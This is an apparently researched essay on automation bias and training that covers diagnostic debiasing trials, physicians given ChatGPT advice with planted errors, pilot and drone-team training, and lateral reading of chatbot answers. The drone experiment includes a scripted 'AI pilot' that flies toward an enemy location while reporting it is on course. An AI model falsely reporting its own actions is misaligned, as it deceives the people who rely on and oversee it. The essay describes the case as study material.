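Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, later tried training doctors before they saw the misleading cases. They taught the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases, rather than teaching about biases, on the theory that a doctor who knows these findings well will notice them even when a wrong diagnosis comes to mind first.

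The experiment involved 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour exercise, each resident worked on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, they wrote a diagnosis and then compared it with alternatives using the three lists of deliberate reflection. They also rated how likely each diagnosis was, underlined findings that several diagnoses shared, circled findings that pointed to only one, and listed findings that would help decide between the diagnoses. They then compared their answers with tables that four specialists had filled in, and marked the deciding findings they had missed.

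A week later, in what looked like a separate study, the residents judged the diagnoses of several cases, including one of viral hepatitis for some residents and one of inflammatory bowel disease for the rest. They then diagnosed six new cases without special instructions. None of the six was either disease, but three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, so half of them resembled the disease each resident had just seen. The table regroups the average scores, from 0 to 1, by whether residents had practised the relevant diseases.

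| | Had practised these diseases | Had not practised them |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, residents who had not practised the diseases gave that case's diagnosis to new cases twice as often as residents who had. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 0.16 after a misleading case, which is statistically significant, and 0.05 without one, which is not. But the difference between these gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.17), so the exercise may have made residents better at diagnosing these diseases in general rather than protecting them from bias.

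Either result would be useful to a hospital, but the benefit depends on which diseases the residents practised. Mamede and colleagues chose the word "immunising" partly because a vaccine also protects against a specific disease and may need several doses. They doubt that one two-hour session would have a lasting effect and suggest regular exercises of the same kind.

### Awareness or knowledge?

Croskerry and others who favour teaching about biases argue that doctors often know the disease they miss but fail to consider it. Royce and colleagues support this with an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases. Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of the cases, and 73% of those involved a lapse in reasoning. These lapses therefore occurred in about 15% of all cases, about five times the 3% attributed to missing knowledge.

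Geoffrey Norman, a researcher at McMaster and a co-author of the seminar trial, takes the other side. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, which he wrote with Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role in diagnostic skill. On this view, a doctor may have read about a disease but not know it well enough to think of it when she sees the patient's findings. Recording her error as a lapse in reasoning would hide the fact that she needs to learn more about the disease.

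Reviews of past errors can't establish whether bias caused them, because the reviewers know how each case ended. Laura Zwaan and colleagues gave experts case histories with two equally likely diagnoses and asked them to identify the doctor's biases. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found about twice as many when the doctor's diagnosis was wrong, although the reasoning was the same.

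Experiments are better evidence, and more of them favour the knowledge side. Practice with look-alike diseases reduced errors, but the seminar and the online forcing tool did not. Deliberate reflection also fits the knowledge side, because it directs doctors to the findings rather than to their own thinking. In a direct comparison of two checklists, a list of 25 possible diagnoses improved accuracy, while general questions about biased thinking made no significant difference.

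Royce and colleagues object that many of the negative trials were poor tests. Students may lack the knowledge to correct an error once they suspect it, and may also lack the experience that makes people prone to some biases. One trial compared residents told to be quick with residents told to reflect, but the groups differed by only 20 seconds per case, and nobody taught the second group how to reflect. These criticisms are fair, but the online trial included practising professionals and gave them a specific tool, and apparently still found no benefit.

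Teaching awareness of biases has also had positive results in some trials. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer mistakes on cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases with biases built in. Both tests used cases designed around the biases, so they don't show how much the training would help with an ordinary mix of patients.

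Royce and colleagues also cite a course that increased residents' awareness of biases for at least a year. That is a long time for a training effect to last, but being more aware of biases is not the same as making more accurate diagnoses. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a published lecture for emergency residents, describes the evidence as mixed but tending to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". Some of those outcomes are easier to improve than diagnoses, so the benefit may not extend to diagnostic accuracy.

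*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies with 1,530 participants. Eight studies reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else. Poor methods don't seem to explain the successes, since five of the seven studies the reviewers rated good had positive results, compared with one of the four they rated poor. Teaching about biases appears to do well, with six successes in eight studies, but the reviewers included Mamede's exercise with look-alike diseases in that group. Only 30 participants were fully qualified specialists. No study followed people over the long term or examined decisions about real patients.

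*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of tools that doctors use during diagnosis, such as checklists, and estimated small improvements in accuracy. A hospital with a few hours for training would do better to have doctors practise comparing easily confused conditions than to teach them a list of biases. Doctors who also learn to reflect will probably need a prompt at work to do it.

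### When the first diagnosis comes from an aid

Doctors can apply deliberate reflection to an aid's diagnosis as well as to their own. It might have helped the Berlin students who opened the right readings but didn't take them in. If they had first written down what each reading should be under the aid's diagnosis, and then the figure on the screen, the contradiction would have been harder to miss.

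The closest test of this idea used suggestions from other doctors. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic teaching, describes a trial in which 79 third-year residents diagnosed written cases that came with a sometimes misleading referral diagnosis. Reflection reduced how often they confirmed a misleading diagnosis, from 25.9% to 17.6%, and raised their accuracy when the referral was right, from 49.1% to 62.0%. If these figures are right, reflection reduced commission errors without increasing underuse. The review prints the second pair of figures in the opposite order from the first, so a trainer should check the original trial before relying on them.

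An aid also differs from a remembered case in ways that could change the result. A doctor can discount her memory of a recent hepatitis patient with little loss, because that patient is a poor reason to diagnose hepatitis in the next one, but discounting an aid that is right 95% of the time may mean rejecting much good advice. The written cases also showed doctors every finding, whereas people using an aid often fail to open the information that would reveal its error. Trials in which doctors received AI advice are therefore a better guide than any of these experiments.

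Time is another obstacle. In an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong point out that doctors can't reflect at length on every case and need some way to choose. Doctors using an aid could reserve reflection for the kinds of case it often gets wrong. To prepare them, a trainer could present pairs of similar cases in which the aid gives the same advice but is right in only one, and have them list the findings that distinguish the two. This would adapt Mamede's exercise to the aid's errors, but it needs testing.

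Reflection protects less against omission errors, because the doctor has no diagnosis to question when the software raises no alert. A specific forcing strategy may work better for these errors if the patient's condition triggers it. A team that orders the same tests for every adult with worsening chest pain will order them whether or not the software has raised an alert.

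## Training clinicians to use AI advice

Reasoning courses teach doctors to question their first diagnosis. AI-literacy courses teach them how AI systems work and fail, and how to use and judge their output. Teams led by researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with doctors who had taken such training. None of the trials included untrained doctors, which limits what they can show about the training's effect.

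### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

The most relevant of the three ran between June and August 2025 and is reported in Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The entry does not mention practice with planted errors or feedback on how often doctors followed wrong advice.

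Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. For 22 doctors, all six recommendations were sound. For the other 22, the researchers had altered three of the recommendations to include subtle but clinically important errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

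The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) was a reasoning score that the researchers specified in advance. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the likeliest, and proposed up to three next steps. They earned points for every part, so a doctor with the wrong final diagnosis could still get credit for the rest. The markers did not know which group a doctor belonged to.

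| Average per case | All advice sound | Three of six wrong | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice and the doctors who never looked at ChatGPT's answers, so they understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the three with wrong advice averaged about 28 points. If the doctors who didn't look at ChatGPT's answers also lost nothing, those who did lost an average of about 40 points on each case with wrong advice. These rough estimates suggest a large effect on doctors who had recently learned to evaluate AI output.

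### Two missing comparisons

This result matters for a hospital that plans to rely on an AI-literacy course as its only safeguard, because trained doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice. But the trial can't show that the course had no effect, because untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or more. *Augmentation or erosion?* reaches the same conclusion and classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

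The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference may combine two effects. Some doctors may have abandoned a diagnosis they would have reached alone. Others may not have known the answer, and did worse than the comparison group only because that group had ChatGPT's correct answer.

An earlier trial from Lahore suggests that the second loss, that of ChatGPT's useful help, could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use LLMs worked through up to six cases using conventional resources, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Taking that much help away on half of the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, the whole difference in the later trial. The comparison is loose, since the doctors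 differed and scores in the later trial were higher overall. Still, the 14 points can't be read as a measure of how often doctors abandoned a right answer because of ChatGPT's advice. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice would have shown how often this happened.

The trained doctors in the earlier trial gained a great deal from ChatGPT, but they must have left some of its good advice unused, because it scored 11.5 points higher by itself than they did with its help. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the trials is weak evidence that the training in Pakistan helped, because Goh's doctors started from a much higher score and had less to gain, and the two trials used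 different models.

AI-literacy courses may also leave out part of the cause of doctors' errors. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same review, doctors received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If doctors defer to confident advice from any source, learning how language models produce false statements will address only some of their errors.

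### Marking the doubtful answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Lahore University of Management Sciences researchers next tried giving more on-screen information to doctors with at least ten hours of training. The doctors again diagnosed six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw the recommendations in plain text, and the other half also saw two cues whenever they opened the ChatGPT panel.

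One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which stayed the same for every case. The other was a colour for each recommendation. The researchers asked three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaged the ratings. The colour was red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident. For example, if the stated accuracy were 88%, an average confidence of 80% would give red and 95% would give orange.

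The completed trial included 72 doctors, and those who saw the colour and stated-accuracy cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Because they always saw both cues, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The colour probably did more, since stated accuracy had only modest effects in the speed-dating experiments. Testing this would take four groups: neither cue, colour only, stated accuracy only, and both.

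Planted errors may also make this method look better than it is. The rating models only have to detect something that a person has inserted into an otherwise sound answer. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other language models may make the same one, especially if they come from the same company, and the recommendation could then appear in green. Doctors who had learned to rely on the colours would be less likely to check it. A fair test would use ChatGPT's natural errors and report separately how doctors did when the colour was misleading.

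Every doctor in the trial was trained, so the result suggests that the colour cues help beyond training alone. It doesn't show that the cues could replace training, or that doctors would judge recommendations any better once the cues were removed.

### A lecture and one case for medical students

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter exercise for 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot built into the exercise, and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

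After students used the chatbot, accuracy improved for 65, fell for 26 and did not change for 94. No group looked at the case a second time without the chatbot, so some of the overall gain may have come from the second look. The students who did worst at first gained most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some may have had bad luck on their first ranking.

The study did not test the effect of the lecture on AI's limitations, because every student heard it. Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter became less accurate, although they had heard the lecture shortly before.

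Students whose accuracy fell and students whose accuracy rose both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether its advice was right. A student who changed her ranking because of the AI would be correct to call it influential, even if she had begun to doubt the new answer. Asking students how confident they were in each ranking would have tested their judgement more directly.

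Hayden and colleagues recommend following such cases with a teacher-led discussion. The teacher could use it to show each of the 26 students which finding in the case contradicted the chatbot's suggestion.

### Practice with deliberately wrong AI output

Several medical publications recommend practice on AI errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. Doctors would also make their own assessment of the patient first, do a structured search for contradictions, and pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The American College of Radiology's *AI-Powered Learning for Smarter Radiology Education* suggests that hospitals collect their AI systems' misreadings for teaching. In one example, residents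 review scans that the AI has flagged for bleeding around the brain and say whether they agree.

Researchers have often shown clinicians wrong AI output to measure how easily it misleads them, rather than to train them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes such experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology. In the chest radiography experiment, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The review found no comparable experiment with sonographers during live scanning. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues that exposed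 111 pre-clinical medical students to plausible errors from a language model to see how susceptible they were.

These experiments came close to failure exposure, but they did not teach participants how to find the errors and then test them on new errors. No published trial appears to have done this with radiologists, pathologists or practising nurses. The best evidence that such practice works still comes from students in simulated control rooms.

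Cao's registry entry, *Effect of AI Critical Appraisal Training on Critical Thinking in Nursing Students*, describes a planned trial that would randomly assign whole classes either to use AI to analyse cases and mark its errors, or to spend the same time on traditional case-based learning. The trial had not begun enrolling students in mid-2026. Its planned measures include scales for critical thinking and AI literacy. Cao would learn more by also testing both groups with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice.

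Teaching sessions in radiology should include cancers that the AI failed to flag as well as healthy tissue that it flagged by mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. A collection of only flagged scans, like those in the bleeding example, would give residents no practice at finding what the AI misses.

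Residents also shouldn't know which cases come from the collection of errors. If they know the AI is wrong, they can disagree with it without checking the scan, which won't prepare them for work. Mixing in correct AI readings of similar scans would make them look for the evidence.

### The trial that hospitals need

To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to either a course on using AI advice or the same hours of unrelated clinical teaching. Ideally, the course would include practice on AI advice with planted errors. Both groups would then diagnose new cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Half of each group would do this within a day or so of the training, and the other half about three months later.

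Such a trial would have to be much larger than those in Pakistan. The Lahore researchers originally planned for 50 doctors, enough to detect an 8-point difference between sound and flawed advice. If training halved the loss from flawed advice, from 14 points to 7, detecting that improvement with the same design would take about 260 doctors, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. They would need about 520 to get an equally precise answer at both test dates. Giving every doctor both sound and flawed advice, and comparing each doctor's results on the two, should reduce these numbers.

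A group of hospitals that already plans to train all its doctors could run this trial with little extra teaching. It could randomly choose which doctors take the course first and use the rest as the untrained comparison group until the delayed test is over.

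## Training pilots to monitor and doubt automation

Airlines have taught people about the weaknesses of automation for much longer than hospitals have. They began because autopilots and warning systems, introduced to prevent accidents, also changed how closely pilots watched their instruments. In 1988, a crew chatting before take-off forgot to set the wing flaps, and the warning system that should have alerted them wasn't working. The aircraft stalled moments after take-off, and 14 people died.

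In audits of more than 2,000 airline flights, crews failed to notice 64% of their own unintentional errors. This figure doesn't measure automation bias, but pilots need the same regular cross-checking of instruments to catch an automated aid's mistakes as to catch their own.

### Professional crews and the false engine fire

Kathleen Mosier's group at NASA's Ames Research Center tested two-person crews of professional pilots in a flight simulator alongside Skitka's experiment with students, and published the full results in 2001. Automation bias persisted despite the second pilot, changes to the display, and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing.

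The study shows that having two pilots doesn't prevent these errors. It can't show whether two pilots make fewer errors than one because, as Skitka points out, it had no group of pilots flying alone. Only the student experiment made that comparison, and it found no significant difference.

One reason a second person may not help, according to Skitka, is that people often put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If the same happens in a cockpit, telling both pilots to be careful will prevent fewer errors than assigning each of them specific instruments to check.

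The simulated flights included a false report of an engine fire. In earlier research, pilots who had faced this event remembered signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown, and the same "phantom memory" appeared in the two-person crews. Three of the Berlin students made a similar mistake about the nitrogen flow. After a session, pilots may therefore tell an instructor that they checked and found confirmation when the instruments had shown none. A recording of the instrument readings would reveal the error to both the pilots and the instructor.

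The best predictors of how pilots handled the test events were their performance on a comparison flight and the importance of the event. The effect of importance suggests that crews gave priority to the events with the worst consequences, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. A training course should therefore score serious and trivial errors separately, because missing a radio call while dealing with an engine problem is a different kind of failure from shutting down a healthy engine.

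According to the published summary of the two studies, the students' lesson on automation bias reduced omission errors, but in Skitka's detailed report it reduced only commission errors. Recommendations to use the lesson to stop people missing unannounced problems may therefore be unreliable.

### Emergencies that pilots know are coming

Pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but these sessions tend to follow standard scenarios. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on the next take-off gets good practice at handling the failure but almost none at recognising it. Recognition matters most for automation bias, because a pilot has to notice a problem before any practised response can help.

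*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports a test of this problem by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots the kinds of emergency that airlines use in training, both in the usual form and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

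The pilots had all trained in the usual way, so the test doesn't show that a different kind of training would have prepared them better. An unexpected emergency is also harder than an expected one, whatever training a pilot has had.

A Dutch experiment published in 2018 compared two kinds of practice. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, which behaves differently from an airliner. If one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side and rolls it. The pilot can correct this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but below about 80 knots these are too weak.

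Each pilot practised 14 runs: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure. The practice was predictable for ten pilots and unpredictable for ten.

| | Predictable practice | Unpredictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| What pilots knew beforehand | What would fail and how to respond | At first, only that something would fail |
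| Order of the failures | All the runs of one kind, then all of the next | Changed every two runs |
| Timing, side of the failure and wind | The same in most runs | Varied between runs |

The unpredictable group got an explanation too, but only after they had faced each failure once. They took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor judging by practice performance would have preferred the predictable course.

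The main test used a combination of failures that neither group had practised. During take-off from a different airport, the right engine slowly lost power until it gave 40% of its thrust. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to realise that slowing down in the usual way could make them lose control. They could instead keep their speed up, or use little power and descend more steeply. The unpredictable group understood the situation better and performed better.

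These results favour unpredictable practice, but the groups were small and not entirely random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance experience. They also tested the pilots in the same session as the practice, so the results don't show whether any benefit lasts the six months or more that may pass before a pilot meets a real failure.

Another test in the experiment was closer to automation bias. After take-off, the displayed speed began to fall behind the aircraft's true speed by one more knot every second. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, its rate of climb, its speed over the ground, or its response to the controls. The two groups did not differ significantly on this test.

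Neither group had practised with a false instrument, and the researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, so the result doesn't mean the training failed. But it is also not evidence that unpredictable practice makes pilots question their instruments in general. The training seems to protect pilots only against variations on the failures they practised. Similarly, students in Berlin who practised with missed alarms were no better at catching false diagnoses.

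A course meant to reduce automation bias should therefore include unpredictable failures of the automation itself. In a session on engine fires, for example, some warnings could be real and others false, and one fire could start without any warning. Pilots would not know which to expect and would have to use the other instruments each time to decide whether there was a fire.

### Knowing what to look for

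Pilots also need to know the aircraft well enough to find evidence that its automation is wrong. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop observed ten crews of active Airbus A330 pilots on a simulated transatlantic flight (*Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, 2014). The A330's fuel system normally runs with almost no help from the crew. In the simulation, the automatic fuel management failed while fuel was leaking at 1.5 kilograms a second, or more than five tonnes an hour.

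The failed automation made the fuel leak hard to recognise because a crew could easily take the warnings about fuel management for the whole problem and overlook the more urgent leak. The pilots had agreed to an "observation study" without knowing what would happen, so they had to work out the problem much as they would on a real flight.

Technical knowledge of the fuel system, understanding of the procedures for diagnosing faults, and a suitable level of trust in the automation were all associated with better performance. The study covered only ten crews and didn't test any training, so it can't show that teaching these things would help, since better pilots may simply know more. Still, the result fits the evidence from medicine, where practice in telling similar diseases apart worked better than general lessons on bias. A pilot who doubts the fuel computer but doesn't know how to recognise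 a leak may still follow the wrong checklist.

### Drone teams with an AI pilot

Some automation now acts as a member of the crew. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 60 people recruited in and around Arizona State University worked in 30 teams to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The participants believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher following a script in another room.

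After the same basic instruction, ten teams received each kind of training:

- **Control training** covered the task, each person's role and how to communicate with the pilot.
- **Coordination training** also encouraged people to share information before others asked for it. During practice, the pilot set an example by asking for or sending important details after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- **Calibration training** aimed to give people realistic expectations. They learned that the AI pilot was still in development and made mistakes, so they would have to be persistent with it. During practice, it was slow to reply, and a researcher told them to resend the message.

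The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures from the second mission onwards. Some affected the equipment, such as a blank screen or a broken message link. Others were mistakes by the AI pilot. In one, it kept asking for information it had already received. In another, it flew at the wrong speed and height for the target. In the last, after a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

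In a study by Johnson and colleagues, teams with coordination training overcame more of the AI pilot's mistakes than control teams did (p = 0.024) and spent less time at each target. Calibration training didn't improve either measure, and neither kind of training made a measurable difference to how teams handled equipment failures. The researchers had expected calibration training to help with the AI pilot's mistakes and coordination training to help with equipment failures.

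One possible reason is that people who regularly exchange speeds, heights and routes have more chances to notice when the pilot's actions don't match them. But a team counted as overcoming a failure only if it fixed the problem and took a good photograph in time, and better teamwork could have helped with that even if people were no quicker to spot the mistake. The cyberattack comes closest to automation bias, because the team had to disbelieve a false report and check the drone's real course, but the analysis combined it with the other two mistakes. The finding needs repeating before anyone bases a course on it, because each group had ten teams and the researchers had not predicted the result.

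Calibration training affected only the answer to one question about trust. At the end of the last mission, teams that had received it agreed more strongly that they trusted the pilot than the other two groups did, although a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues think this trust withstood the pilot's failures because people had expected them. Such trust may help a team keep working with a useful but imperfect system, but it is poor evidence of less automation bias, since these teams were not measurably better at handling the pilot's mistakes.

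The training also gave them little practice in doubting the pilot. The failure they faced was a late reply, which was obvious and easily fixed by resending the message. In a better exercise, the pilot would have confidently reported the wrong course, and the team would have had to find the contradiction on the navigator's screen.

### What regulators ask of airlines

Aviation regulators address automation bias by having pilots train to monitor automation, handle unexpected events, and fly without automation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which two aviation bodies set up to advise the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), studied how crews manage an aircraft's path and energy with modern automation. Its 29 findings and 18 recommendations cover both pilot training and equipment design.

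According to *FAA’s AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, FAA Advisory Circular 120-71B advises pilots to watch the flight instruments as closely as when flying by hand. Each time they change a setting on the autopilot's control panel, they should also check the flight mode annunciator, a small display that shows what the autopilot is now set to do, and then confirm that the aircraft is following the intended path.

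Unlike a general warning, this tells pilots when to check and where to look. For instance, the annunciator can show that the autopilot is in the wrong mode, and the flight instruments can show that the aircraft isn't doing what the display suggests. But pilots make this check many times on every flight and almost always find nothing wrong, so they could start to do it without taking in what they see, as many of the Berlin students did. An instructor could test for this by occasionally setting the annunciator to show an unexpected mode and seeing whether the pilot notices.

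Under the EU's standard scheme for recurrent training, airline pilots take a proficiency check every six months, and their training in crew coordination must cover its main topics, including automation and monitoring, over each three-year period. A pilot could therefore make several simulator visits for other reasons between lessons on automation. During the 2010s, regulators in Europe and the United States also moved towards requiring training for startle and surprise.

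Other requirements concern what pilots do after they notice a problem. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a US requirement, with a deadline of March 12, 2019, for training in full stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift. In simulators that don't reproduce a full stall well enough, pilots can practise only the approach to one. This training could save a crew after the automation fails, but it doesn't directly teach them to notice the failure.

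Flying by hand may have a similar limit. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports on another study by Casner and raises the concern that pilots who depend heavily on automation may lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. An hour of steering by hand may maintain a pilot's skill at controlling the aircraft without giving much practice at those thinking skills. An instructor could add that practice by asking pilots to predict the aircraft's next turn, height or fuel level before they look at the computer's figure.

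No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these requirements makes pilots less likely to follow a wrong directive or miss a problem that the automation doesn't report. Airlines could run such a test during the simulator sessions their pilots already attend on a fixed schedule. An airline could train half its crews with false and missing warnings at one session, then give every crew an unannounced automation failure at the next. Like any test that relies on a single first failure, this one would need about 200 crews in each group, or 800 pilots in total, to detect a halving of errors.

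For now, the main argument that educating pilots works comes from accident records. Advanced autopilots spread to about half the US airline fleet between 1983 and 1996, but the crash rate stayed much the same. It then fell to its present low level around the time airlines began teaching pilots how automation works, how it affects their attention, and how to treat it as a useful but fallible team member. Supporters of this explanation note that the cockpit and the supply of new pilots changed little in those years. But airlines also began installing better terrain-warning systems in the late 1990s, and crashes have many causes besides automation bias. Pilot education may well have contributed to the fall, but accident rates alone can't show by how much.

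## Teaching people to check chatbot answers

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check other instruments, but someone who doubts a chatbot usually has to find the evidence first, often on a subject they know little about. Schools and universities already teach lateral reading, a way of doing this for websites. Newer AI literacy courses teach how chatbots work, how they fail and how to use them.

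Such courses may make people feel more literate, check more, or be right more often. Any of these can improve without the others. People in the MIT News report felt they were getting better at judging news while they were getting worse. People can also check an answer and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### How lateral reading works

Lateral reading is based on how professional fact checkers evaluate websites. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study its content, design and "About" page, and official-looking pages often fooled them. The fact checkers read laterally, leaving an unfamiliar site almost at once to find out what others said about it, and they judged sites faster and more accurately.

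The method has five steps:

1. Stop reading the unfamiliar page before forming a view of it.
2. Open a new tab and search for the organisation or author.
3. Skim the search results and choose a source that you already have reason to trust.
4. Find out who is behind the page, what they know about the subject, and what they might gain from it.
5. Go back and judge the claim, looking at its evidence and at what other sources say.

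A lesson that Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) designed for *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* shows why it matters to look up a source before trusting it. The teacher first judges two sources on appearance alone. One is the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which looks plain, has a ".com" address and asks for donations. The other is a social media post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, which gives a specific fact and links to an article. Students then look both up and find that the foundation is a respected charity, and that US regulators have repeatedly warned the doctor's company about illegal health claims for its products.

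By pairing a plain source that deserves trust with an impressive one that doesn't, the lesson teaches discrimination as well as suspicion.

### Adapting it to a chatbot

A chatbot's answer has no author to look up, and the reputation of the company that built the chatbot is little help in deciding whether a particular sentence is true. The reader therefore has to split the answer into claims and check each one against a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

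Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether her school should raise money for the Against Malaria Foundation. The invented answer reads: "The foundation is a British charity that supplies insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rates it as highly cost-effective. Each net works for ten years, so one fundraiser will protect families for a decade." She could check it like this:

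| Claim | Where to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation is a British charity that supplies treated nets | Its Wikipedia entry and the news articles cited there | Right |
| GiveWell rates it as highly cost-effective | GiveWell's own website | Right |
| Each net works for ten years | World Health Organization guidance on nets | Wrong: about three years |
| One fundraiser will protect families for a decade | Depends on the third claim | Unsupported |

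The student can still recommend the charity, but she should leave the claim about a decade of protection off her poster. If she rejected the whole answer because of one error, she would lose two correct and useful facts.

When a chatbot gives a link, the reader should open it, see whether the page supports the claim, and look up what other sources say about the site if it is unfamiliar. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check. Long answers can contain dozens of claims, so it makes sense to start with those that would change the reader's decision if they were wrong.

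This method will catch commission errors but not omission errors, because a reader can't check a claim that the chatbot left out. If the answer hadn't mentioned a better charity, every sentence could pass the check and the student still wouldn't know about that charity. A separate search on the original question, ideally before she reads the chatbot's answer, gives her some chance of finding it.

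Sometimes the information needed to check a chatbot's answer is on the same website. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. A customer could have found the mistake by comparing the two, but would have needed a reason to look.

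### Classroom trials of lateral reading

The main American trial was in the public schools of Lincoln, Nebraska. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course, and Wineburg and colleagues compared 271 of their students with 228 in ordinary classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. The Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*, written by the team behind the lessons, reports that these students' ability to find good information nearly doubled compared with the control group.

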